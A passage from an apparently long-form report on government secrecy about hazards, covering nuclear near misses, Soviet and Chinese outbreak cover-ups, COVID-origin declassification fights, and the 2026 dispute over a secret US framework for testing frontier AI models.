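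Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists several features that could have looked like preparations for a real attack. The United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe in radio silence for a larger series of exercises, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. In response, the Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded most other military flights for a week, and moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert but decided against raising the alert level of Western forces. According to a later review, he acted on instinct, without guidance.

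In 1984 an American intelligence estimate, prompted by the NATO exercise Able Archer, concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of war. The State Department asked for a sanitised version to give to NATO allies. That version left out the exercise, even though allied governments had taken part in it.

In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a small group of outsiders with high clearances, re-examined the evidence using hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger", and that the president had received assessments that understated the risk.

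The scare was public by 1990, because Oleg Gordievsky, a British agent inside the KGB, described it in a book he co-wrote after defecting. A journalist revealed in 1991 that the board's review existed. The review stayed secret until October 2015, when the interagency appeals panel released most of it, eleven years after the National Security Archive asked for it. A year earlier, the Air Force had claimed that parts of a different report related to the exercise, by then thirty years old, could be kept secret on all nine available grounds.

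Some passages deserved protection because the board relied on intercepted Soviet communications, and most of what it wrote about them remains blacked out. The review is cautious about those intercepts and notes that the exercise would have seemed even more harmless without one of them. But the government could have published the review's conclusion, that the danger had been underrated and intelligence agencies had been overconfident, in the early 1990s without identifying any intercept.

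Historians still disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. Simon Miles argued in 2020, using Warsaw Pact archives, that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise. The board had full access to American files but not to Soviet ones, so its judgment isn't conclusive. Scholars debated the danger for 25 years without access to the board's study, the best American one on the subject.

The US government also withdrew records it had already published. Before retiring in 1989, Perroots wrote a memo asking what would have happened if he had responded to the Soviet alert. The State Department printed it in its official history in February 2021, along with a CIA reply that accepted the possibility of "serious escalatory consequences", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021). The CIA then refused to release the same memo in full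 under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2022 the National Security Archive posted the CIA's censored copy beside the published text. An appeals court upheld the refusal in June 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Nat’l Sec. Archive v. CIA* (2024). Citing that ruling, the State Department reissued its history without the war scare records. The National Security Archive responded in November 2025 by publishing copies of the removed records. Foreign intelligence services had already had time to copy the memo, so removing it mostly made historians' work harder.

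### Kyshtym and Chernobyl

On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. The tank's cooling had failed, the waste had dried out, and the remaining salts blew up with the force of perhaps 70 tonnes of TNT or more. Contamination spread about 300 kilometres downwind. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people, most of them months later and without a proper explanation. A local newspaper told its readers that the strange glow in the sky was the northern lights. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town shown on ordinary maps, which left out the city beside the plant.

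Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, apparently assuming that Western experts already knew. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority called his account rubbish. CIA documents released in 1977 after a freedom-of-information request showed that the agency had been collecting reports of an accident there since around the end of the 1950s. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

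Moscow was hiding a plutonium plant of obvious military importance, but the CIA's silence is harder to explain. The Soviet government already knew about its own accident, so American secrecy could only hide from it how much the CIA had learned, and from whom. Routine is enough to explain the silence, because intelligence agencies rarely publish what they learn. The reports were also confused, and some described a nuclear explosion or a reactor accident. Many people suspect that the agency wanted to protect the young American nuclear industry from bad publicity, but no released document proves this.

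The United States also stored similar waste in tanks, notably at Hanford in Washington State, so people working there had reason to want details of the accident. In 1980 three scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, John Trabalka, Dean Eyman and Stanley Auerbach, reconstructed much of what had happened from open Soviet papers on radioactivity in lakes, plants and animals. Soviet ecologists had published their measurements for years without saying where the contamination came from. Oak Ridge could have begun that work much earlier if somebody had told the laboratory about the accident.

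Soviet secrecy did the most damage at Chernobyl, because it misled the people running the reactor. The plant used a Soviet design called the RBMK, in which graphite sustains the nuclear reaction and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it boils away the reaction can speed up. The control rods made this worse. Each had a graphite section hanging beneath the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators inserted rods from their fully raised position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the power there. Under unfavourable conditions, inserting the rods with the emergency shutdown button could cause a power surge.

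Soviet specialists had learned of this gradually. An RBMK near Leningrad suffered a fuel accident in 1975, and staff at other plants heard little about it. Tests at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983 revealed the effect of the control rods. The design institute informed other RBMK plants and promised changes, but these hadn't been made at Chernobyl by April 26, 1986. That day, the operators of its fourth reactor pressed the shutdown button at the end of a badly run test, and the reactor exploded.

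The government began evacuating the neighbouring city of Pripyat about a day and a half later. It told the country nothing until the evening of April 28, after radioactivity had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Within months, that delay led to a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. In August, Soviet experts gave an international meeting in Vienna a surprisingly full description of the accident, but blamed it mainly on the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first largely accepted this explanation. In 1992, with new information from Soviet investigators, they revised their report and put much more weight on the reactor's design.

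Secrecy was only part of the cause of the accident. The design institute did write to the plants about the control-rod flaw, but nobody acted urgently on the letter, and the operators broke some rules they did know. Still, a foreign enemy could have done very little with knowledge of the flaw without being in the control room, while the operators who worked there hadn't been told how dangerous it was.

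### Accidents too visible to hide

Some accidents were too visible for governments to keep secret. On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. Three hit land, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off, spreading plutonium over farmland. The fourth sank in the Mediterranean. Villagers saw the wreckage fall among their houses, and American troops soon arrived with radiation detectors and began removing soil.

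The US government acknowledged within days that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, but did not admit until March that one was missing. The Spanish government wanted the nuclear aspect played down, and a press officer referred to the bomb as "the thing that is not a bomb". The Navy recovered it in April and let photographers see it. The only part of the search worth keeping secret was the bomb's likely position on the seabed, since a Soviet crew would have wanted to find it first. Denying that a bomb was missing did little to protect that position while a fleet was searching in full view.

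The American warning system's false alarms also became news quickly. On November 9, 1979, screens at several military headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. The screens had shown data from a simulated attack that had got into the live system. In June 1980, a failed 46-cent computer chip twice produced false reports of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

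Newspapers reported the 1979 alarm almost immediately, and within a week the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to President Jimmy Carter to complain. In October 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report that counted, over eighteen months, 147 false indications of attack serious enough to need evaluation. The Air Force built a separate site for software tests so nobody would have to run them on the live system.

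Thousands of aircrew, controllers and mechanics at many bases had seen these alerts. In the hypothetical model of an official's choice, disclosure became the safer course once about a dozen people knew, each with a 1% chance of leaking. Petrov's alarm, by contrast, took place in one bunker, in a country without a free press. Moscow learned from the disclosures of 1979 and 1980 that American computers could go badly wrong. There is no public evidence that this gave it any military advantage, although Soviet leaders may have worried more about an accidental American launch.

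### Do secret organisations learn from near misses?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked why American nuclear forces had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or war. Optimists held that organisations can run dangerous technologies almost without error if they use backup systems, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Pessimists such as Charles Perrow argued that complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found many more near misses in the files than he had expected, and mostly agreed with the pessimists.

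He thought learning was especially difficult for such organisations. Operators who fear blame report fewer mistakes, and commanders have a reason to describe a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. Even honest people can disagree about whether an event shows that they do. Wellerstein quotes a Sandia engineer on Goldsboro who remarks that some would say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others would point out that all but one of its switches had operated. Sagan thought secrecy added to these difficulties because the unit that has the near miss can keep the lesson from other units with the same weakness, and outsiders can't demand that anyone apply it.

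On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. Simulated data also caused the 1979 alarm. The repetition suggests that secrecy was a cause but doesn't prove it, because organisations also repeat mistakes that everyone knows about.

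The Thule bomber was a backup that created a hazard of its own. If the radar station went silent, the bomber's crew could report whether the base had been attacked. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the station and caused an accidental nuclear explosion, both the radar and the bomber would have been destroyed, and the accident would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack. He found no sign that the planners had considered this. Flights carrying nuclear weapons continued for seven years after Goldsboro, and Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that the Pentagon stopped them only after the Thule crash. The public could see the last two accidents in that series but had never heard how close the first, at Goldsboro, had come to a nuclear explosion.

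Sandia's records give Sagan some direct support. Its 1959 safety study reports difficulty getting accident data from the armed services and recommends a channel for reporting every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for decades, wrote a history of the subject in 2001 and tried to keep its classification low so that specialists across the government could read it, but Sandia distributed it at a higher level. He prepared a shorter version, and the Energy Department raised its classification too, according to the National Security Archive. Stevens himself supported some secrecy. In 1961 he had recommended restricting weapon manuals because they taught a potential saboteur too much.

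Secret reviews did make nuclear weapons safer. After the Thule accident, experts set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental explosion, and Sandia's engineers designed electrical systems meant to stay safe in a fire or a crash. They also urged coded locks and a rule that nobody should be alone with a weapon. One review found that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with the circuits of a submarine's Polaris missile and launch it. The Navy first proposed a partial fix, then had to spend millions of dollars on a proper one. None of these changes required public pressure, and publishing the Polaris fault before the Navy repaired it would have been reckless.

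The internal reviews worked less well when the repairs were unwelcome. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed retirement or modification, and Stevens recalled that the government responded with "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's staff then showed Pentagon officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, and the officials were furious. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted in principle that several weapons needed urgent attention, but a Sandia history finished in 1987 still listed four of them as a concern. During the 1980s, senior officials dodged questions about the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried while on alert. By 1990 Senator John Glenn had taken up the issue, Sandia's directors had testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* had exposed the problem. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, then took the missile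 off alert bombers.

That year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the whole arsenal. The Drell panel had access to the secret files and published its findings in December 1990. It reported that, according to new three-dimensional computer models, some weapons had a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than designers had believed. Only about a quarter of the stockpile used the less sensitive explosives then available, and a little over half had the modern electrical safety system. The panel also questioned the design of the Navy's newest submarine warhead, the W88, whose sensitive explosives sat close to the missile's propellant. The Navy did not change the W88, but the government sped up the retirement of several older weapons, partly because the Cold War was ending.

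The secret system's own engineers found nearly all these problems, as its defenders can fairly point out. But they found some of them sixteen years before the Drell panel reported, and progress on the most stubborn cases came only when Congress and the press became involved. The panel's members had clearances, and Foster had once directed Livermore, but they answered to Congress and not to the agencies that built and deployed the bombs. Their work is therefore better evidence for independent review by people with clearances than for leaving an agency to correct itself. The panel also published its general findings without revealing a usable weapon design.

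The delays vary widely, even within one country. Each delay below runs from the event to the year the public could first read a credible account of the main danger, whether or not the government had confirmed it.

| Event | Year | Year of substantial disclosure | Delay | Route of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish consent to nuclear weapons in Greenland | 1957 | 1995 | 38 years | Declassified US records, pressure from former Thule workers, then a Danish government report |
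| Kyshtym explosion | 1957 | 1976 | 19 years (32 to Soviet confirmation) | Exiled scientist, then CIA files released on request |
| Goldsboro near-detonation | 1961 | 2013 | 52 years (a garbled account appeared after one) | Journalist's freedom-of-information request |
| Palomares crash | 1966 | 1966 | Days (about six weeks for the missing bomb) | Witnesses, reporters and official statements |
| Thule crash | 1968 | 1968 | One day | Pentagon announcement |
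| US warning-system false alarms | 1979 and 1980 | 1979 and 1980 | Days | Press reports, then a Senate report |
| RBMK control-rod flaw | Found in 1983 | 1992 | 9 years | Revised international report after the Chernobyl disaster |
| Soviet satellite false alarm | 1983 | 1990s | Roughly a decade | Retired general's account |
| Able Archer war scare | 1983 | 1990 | 7 years (32 for the US review) | Defector's book, then an appeal to the declassification panel |

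## Hidden biological programmes and outbreaks

An outbreak can start with one patient and cross an ocean in a week, whereas a nuclear accident does most of its harm downwind. A government that hides an outbreak therefore endangers people in countries it doesn't govern. With early notice, doctors know which disease to look for, so they can isolate patients and choose the right drug, and other countries can check travellers. In *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (2002), the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin concluded that secrecy, military or otherwise, can directly delay diagnosis in a fatal epidemic.

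Hazard information is easier to separate from design information in an outbreak than it was in the bird flu papers. News that people in one district are dying of an unusual pneumonia does little to help anyone build a weapon. The exception is an outbreak that starts in a secret weapons laboratory, because news of it also exposes the laboratory.

### The wind at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and people don't normally catch it from each other. After reports reached the Western press early in 1980, Soviet medical journals reported that the victims had eaten contaminated meat or handled sick animals. American agencies believed that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention,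 which bans such weapons, so it had a strong reason to blame infected animals rather than a laboratory leak.

Soviet doctors brought that account to the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk, listened to them with several colleagues, who agreed with him that the doctors' case was plausible but needed more evidence. The visit he had asked for took place only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

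By then the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) instead relies on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with relatives and survivors, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. From these it identifies 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

They then worked out where the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had worked or lived in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory, Compound 19, to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died in six villages further along that line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended reserve classes at an army base inside the strip, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport weather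 records showed the wind blowing along the strip for most of that Monday and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern.

Meselson's team could not find out what Compound 19 had been doing or what caused the release. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a later review, reports that staff had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it. It also repeats much higher death tolls of about 105 and a thousand. The larger figure looks unlikely because the gravestones and autopsies closely match the official list, but the team did no interviews inside Compound 19.

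Local doctors identified anthrax by April 11, gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the worst-hit district. But posters warned residents about uninspected meat, police shot stray dogs, and the military took little or no part in the medical response. According to the team's case table, at least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill on April 12 or later, ten days or more after the release. If staff at Compound 19 knew of the leak and had telephoned the city's hospitals, doctors could have started giving antibiotics to people downwind, including those at a ceramics factory where 18 of the patients worked. It is impossible to say how many would have lived, because the spores can survive in the lungs for weeks.

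Boris Yeltsin had run the Communist Party in the region in 1979. In May 1992, as Russia's president, he said the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". The head of his disarmament committee then publicly doubted this claim.

### A weapons programme disguised as a drug company

Soviet leaders decided to build a large biological weapons programme at about the time President Richard Nixon ended the American one in November 1969, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction. Compound 19 belonged to the army, but much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that passed for a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its deputy chief until 1992, put its staff at more than 30,000, and estimates for the whole programme go as high as about 60,000.

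The Soviet Union kept Biopreparat secret for most of two decades, which shows that a secret can stay deep even when many people know it. In the invented model of an official's choice, a secret known to tens of thousands of people should leak almost at once. But most Biopreparat employees knew only their own part of the work, and a Soviet scientist who wanted to leak had no free press to contact.

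Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and disclosed the programme. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private but didn't tell their own publics, partly because they didn't want to weaken him. Their secrecy was somewhat like the CIA's silence about Kyshtym, but more justified. Under this private pressure, the Soviets let Western experts visit several laboratories in January 1991, although they hid a good deal from them.

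Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme was a trick and that a secret programme still existed. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found nothing. The Soviet Union had kept competing with the American programme for twenty years after it ended. Nixon had announced his decision publicly, but the Soviet side did not find it credible. An earlier exchange of visits might have helped, though Soviet leaders would have had to let Americans into their own laboratories.

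### Smallpox on the Aral Sea

Around July 15, 1971, a research ship called the *Lev Berg* set out on the Aral Sea. A young fisheries biologist on board came home to Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people in Soviet Kazakhstan, with smallpox. Ten people caught it and three died before mass vaccination stopped the outbreak. The Soviet government told the outside world nothing, although it had proposed the international campaign to eradicate the disease. According to *Super strain of smallpox suspected in unreported 1971 Soviet outbreak*, senior leaders were involved in the suppression, starting with the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov.

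A Kazakh medical official later gave American researchers a copy of the secret Soviet report on the outbreak. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report*, announced its translation and suggested that the virus might have come from an open-air test on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea where the Soviet military tested germ weapons. The Soviet report attributes the outbreak to a natural infection that the biologist picked up in one of the ports. Alan Zelicoff, an American physician, interviewed her three decades later and argued that the virus had reached the ship through the air. Relias Media's *Fear of airborne smallpox is behind push to vaccinate* calls his analysis provocative but partly speculative.

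Zelicoff's best support comes from Petr Burgasov, a retired general who told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that a smallpox test had caused deaths in Aralsk after a research boat came within 15 kilometres of the island. He did not say what year this happened, according to RFE/RL. His reliability is questionable because, as a deputy health minister, he had helped to write up the tainted-meat explanation for Sverdlovsk and so had been willing to mislead foreigners before. But he had much less to gain from this admission than from a denial.

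The secrecy doesn't show whether the outbreak was natural or came from a weapons test. Soviet officials would have had a reason to hide even a natural outbreak so close to the island, since foreign epidemiologists might have asked to visit. The doctors who wrote the report may not have known about the weapons tests, in which case a natural explanation was the best they could reach. Need-to-know rules would then have kept the most important possibility from the people investigating the deaths.

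### Three American projects

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it without live germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist could do the same unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

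The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with germs for protective purposes, but its separate ban on weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes has no such exception. Some officials in the Clinton administration therefore thought a test model of a germ bomb broke the treaty. Others answered that a model meant for studying a threat was not designed for hostile use.

The United States had also left these projects out of the yearly biodefence declarations that treaty members had promised to make, though the promise has no legal force. Critics said that undeclared work looks exactly like a weapons programme from outside, and that the United States would have been alarmed to find Iran doing it. Defenders replied that declaring the projects would show enemies which attacks the United States feared and where its defences were weak.

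The defenders have a strong argument for keeping the results secret. If the vaccine had failed against the modified strain, publishing that before a better one existed would have been dangerous. Their argument for hiding the projects' existence and purpose is weaker, because an annual declaration could have given both in a paragraph. Alibek's long-held belief in a secret American programme shows the harm such silence can do. But without inspections, even a declaration might not have satisfied a suspicious rival. In July 2001 the Bush administration had rejected a draft inspection agreement for the treaty, partly because it thought inspectors would expose biodefence secrets. Coe and Vaynman model the same difficulty.

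Within weeks, somebody posted letters containing anthrax that infected 22 people and killed five (Medical Xpress, 2016). The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, which would mean the attack came from inside the defence programme. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

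### When an epidemic is a state secret

According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, Chinese rules from 1996 made any outbreak of infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor who told a journalist before then risked prosecution. In the United States, nuclear information classed as Restricted Data is similarly secret by default.

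The first known patient with SARS, a new and often deadly pneumonia, fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. In late January experts sent the provincial health bureau a report on the disease, marked top secret. Huang recounts that it lay unopened for three days because nobody authorised to read it was available. In the second week of February the government gave the World Health Organization its first figures, 305 cases and five deaths, and said the outbreak was under control. Ten days later a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

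Officials kept hiding SARS cases in Beijing. In April Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, told reporters that the capital's military hospitals held far more patients than the government admitted. The health minister and the city's mayor lost their posts, and Beijing's official count rose from 37 to 339 in a day. SARS killed 774 people worldwide before it disappeared that summer. China then built an electronic system that let hospitals report infections directly to national health officials, and international rules on reporting outbreaks became stricter.

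The new system worked poorly in Wuhan in December 2019 because local officials wanted to vet the reports first. On January 3, 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness. The same day, the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission, and to hand over or destroy their samples. Chinese officials later defended the order on samples as a safety measure. Handling an unknown virus in an ordinary laboratory is risky, but that risk doesn't explain the ban on publication.

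Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus that causes COVID-19 by the first days of January 2020. The sequence became public on January 11, when a team under Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai released it through an Australian colleague without official approval. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Chinese officials first said publicly on January 20 that the virus was clearly spreading between people, and they sealed off Wuhan three days later.

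A group at the University of Southampton estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February 2020 if it had introduced its control measures one week sooner, and 95% fewer if it had introduced them three weeks sooner. Earlier publicity would not necessarily have led to earlier measures, since many governments did little in February 2020 with the warning they had. But withholding the virus's genetic sequence delayed foreign laboratories in designing tests and vaccines from it, and protected no military secret that anyone has identified.

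### What Congress ordered released

Nobody has established where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. Many virologists favour a natural origin. The earliest known cases cluster around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and SARS had reached people through such animals. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the authorities cleared the market quickly. Supporters of a laboratory origin point out that the pandemic began in the city of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected and experimented on related bat viruses, and that China has not opened the institute's records. They have no evidence that the institute held the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak. China's secrecy is weak evidence for either side, since Beijing also hid the spread of SARS, which few scientists doubt was natural.

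The US Congress passed the *COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023* without a single vote against it. The Act gave the director of national intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information" on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic, including the institute's work with the Chinese army, its coronavirus research and any of its staff who had fallen ill in autumn 2019. In *Statement on Signing the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023*, Biden (2023) promised to release as much as possible, consistent with his constitutional authority to protect information whose disclosure would harm national security, which in effect left the final decision with him.

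On June 23, five days late, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published a ten-page report that gave the agencies' conclusions but very little of the intelligence behind them. According to a passage quoted by Townhall, a conservative website, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought infection from an animal was the most likely origin. The FBI and the Energy Department leaned towards a laboratory. The report said that some of the institute's researchers had been ill that autumn, but that their symptoms fitted many diseases.

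In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided about the origin of COVID-19, judged with low confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). ODNI released a memo recording this change, dated that month, to U.S. Right to Know in June 2026, after the campaign group sued for it. Hart compared that copy with a fuller one released in November in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory explanation. Among the passages ODNI had blacked out in June was the sentence saying that the CIA had low confidence in its judgment, which newspapers had already reported in January 2025.

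Classification is only one of ODNI's reasons for its redactions. In a covering letter, DiNatale (2026), the official in charge of releases, cited the executive order on classification, the statute on intelligence sources, the exemptions for law enforcement and, for the State Department, the exemption for internal advice. A scientific review of the virus that a State Department office received in October 2020 is withheld under the same internal-advice exemption, according to Rational Ground's *A Paper Trail of Trying to Look Under Rocks*. Related emails, which the department released in October and November 2026, show that in December 2020 its officials drafted a cable asking China for formal consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

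The largest and most misleading release came on June 18, 2026, when the departing intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, published 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci had led the US infectious disease institute during the pandemic. DiResta (2026) checked the documents against Gabbard's claims in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*. American money did reach coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, which was already well known, but no document links that research to the pandemic virus. Gabbard also accused Fauci of steering the intelligence agencies, but the emails show officials rejecting him as an outside reviewer because he would appear to have a conflict of interest. According to Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled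 Congress*, Fauci has called accusations of a cover-up "preposterous". He considers both a lab origin and a natural origin possible, but thinks the evidence leans towards a natural one.

U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes a valuable document in the release, a May 2020 study by the Livermore laboratory that helps explain why some government experts took a laboratory origin seriously so early. Racket News' *The Covid Cover-Up Suffers a Blow in Court* reports, from another lawsuit, that Defense Intelligence Agency analysts had considered the possibility by March 27, 2020. At the time, many prominent scientists and officials were telling the public that the idea was baseless. These documents don't show that the virus came from a laboratory, but the government could have said in 2020, without revealing any sources,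 that its analysts considered the question open.

At the end of 2026 the agencies still disagreed about the origins of COVID. In the file released to U.S. Right to Know, nine consecutive pages were still fully redacted, as were the names of two agencies that had changed their confidence because of new reporting. ODNI said it could release no more. A retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed this, saying that reports on the virus's origins had stayed readable after redaction (Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

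Some of the missing information may not be in Washington. Hart quotes an October 2023 memo in which the National Intelligence Council listed the main gaps in what the agencies knew about the pandemic's origin. The council wrote "No specific action planned" beside the first two. By January 2025 the agencies intended to set up an independent panel of outside experts. The 2023 memo also said that information showing a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative of it would count heavily for a laboratory origin, but any such records would be in China.

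## Government secrecy about tests of advanced AI

American agencies test AI models, and for a while they published some of the results. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes released joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots. The American institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It later published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

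By June 2026 the centre had reportedly lost permission to publish, though it was expected to keep testing models for the government. Gizmodo, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who told it to stop publishing. Officials could do this by instructing the staff, without having to classify anything. That month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

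### How the testing framework works

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things.

The agencies had to create a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how well an AI model can attack or defend computer systems. They also had to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

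The other was a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building will be covered, give the government early access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get it early. The government has access for up to 30 days before the partners get the model, which may be earlier than the public release. If a company plans to give a model to a few banks on May 1 and to everyone on June 1, the government's 30 days begin on April 1.

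The order rules out compulsory licences for releasing models, so a company can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers stay out. It also notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which may make other companies feel less free to refuse.

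The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished, but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had no plan to publish the document, and that much of the industry didn't know which models it covered.

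Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that his company had submitted its powerful new model, Astra, for review, and he called the process "productive".

### The lawsuit, and which parts are classified

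Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates against abuses of executive power, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework on August 7. The cyber director's office replied ten days later, citing "limited resources" and giving no release date, according to the group's lawyer (El-Mallawany 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). The group sued on September 1. It argues that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

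In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus posted some of the pages online, and those were almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. On October 30 the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* first reported the refusal on November 2, noting that it came despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*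 (2026) gives a fuller account of the government's letter, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages.

| Material | Is it classified? | Grounds for keeping it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks | Yes | The executive order |
| Threshold for a covered model | Yes, according to Axios | The NSA shares it with developers "as appropriate" |
| The seven-page framework | The government now claims so | Exemptions for classified information, for information that a 2015 cybersecurity law protects, and for internal advice |
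| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | The government claims so | Exemptions for classified information, for the same 2015 law, and for confidential business information |
| A May 2026 draft of the executive order that discusses legal authority | No claim that it is | Exemption for internal and legal advice |
| CAISI's test reports | No public claim that they are | Officials' reported instruction to stop publishing |

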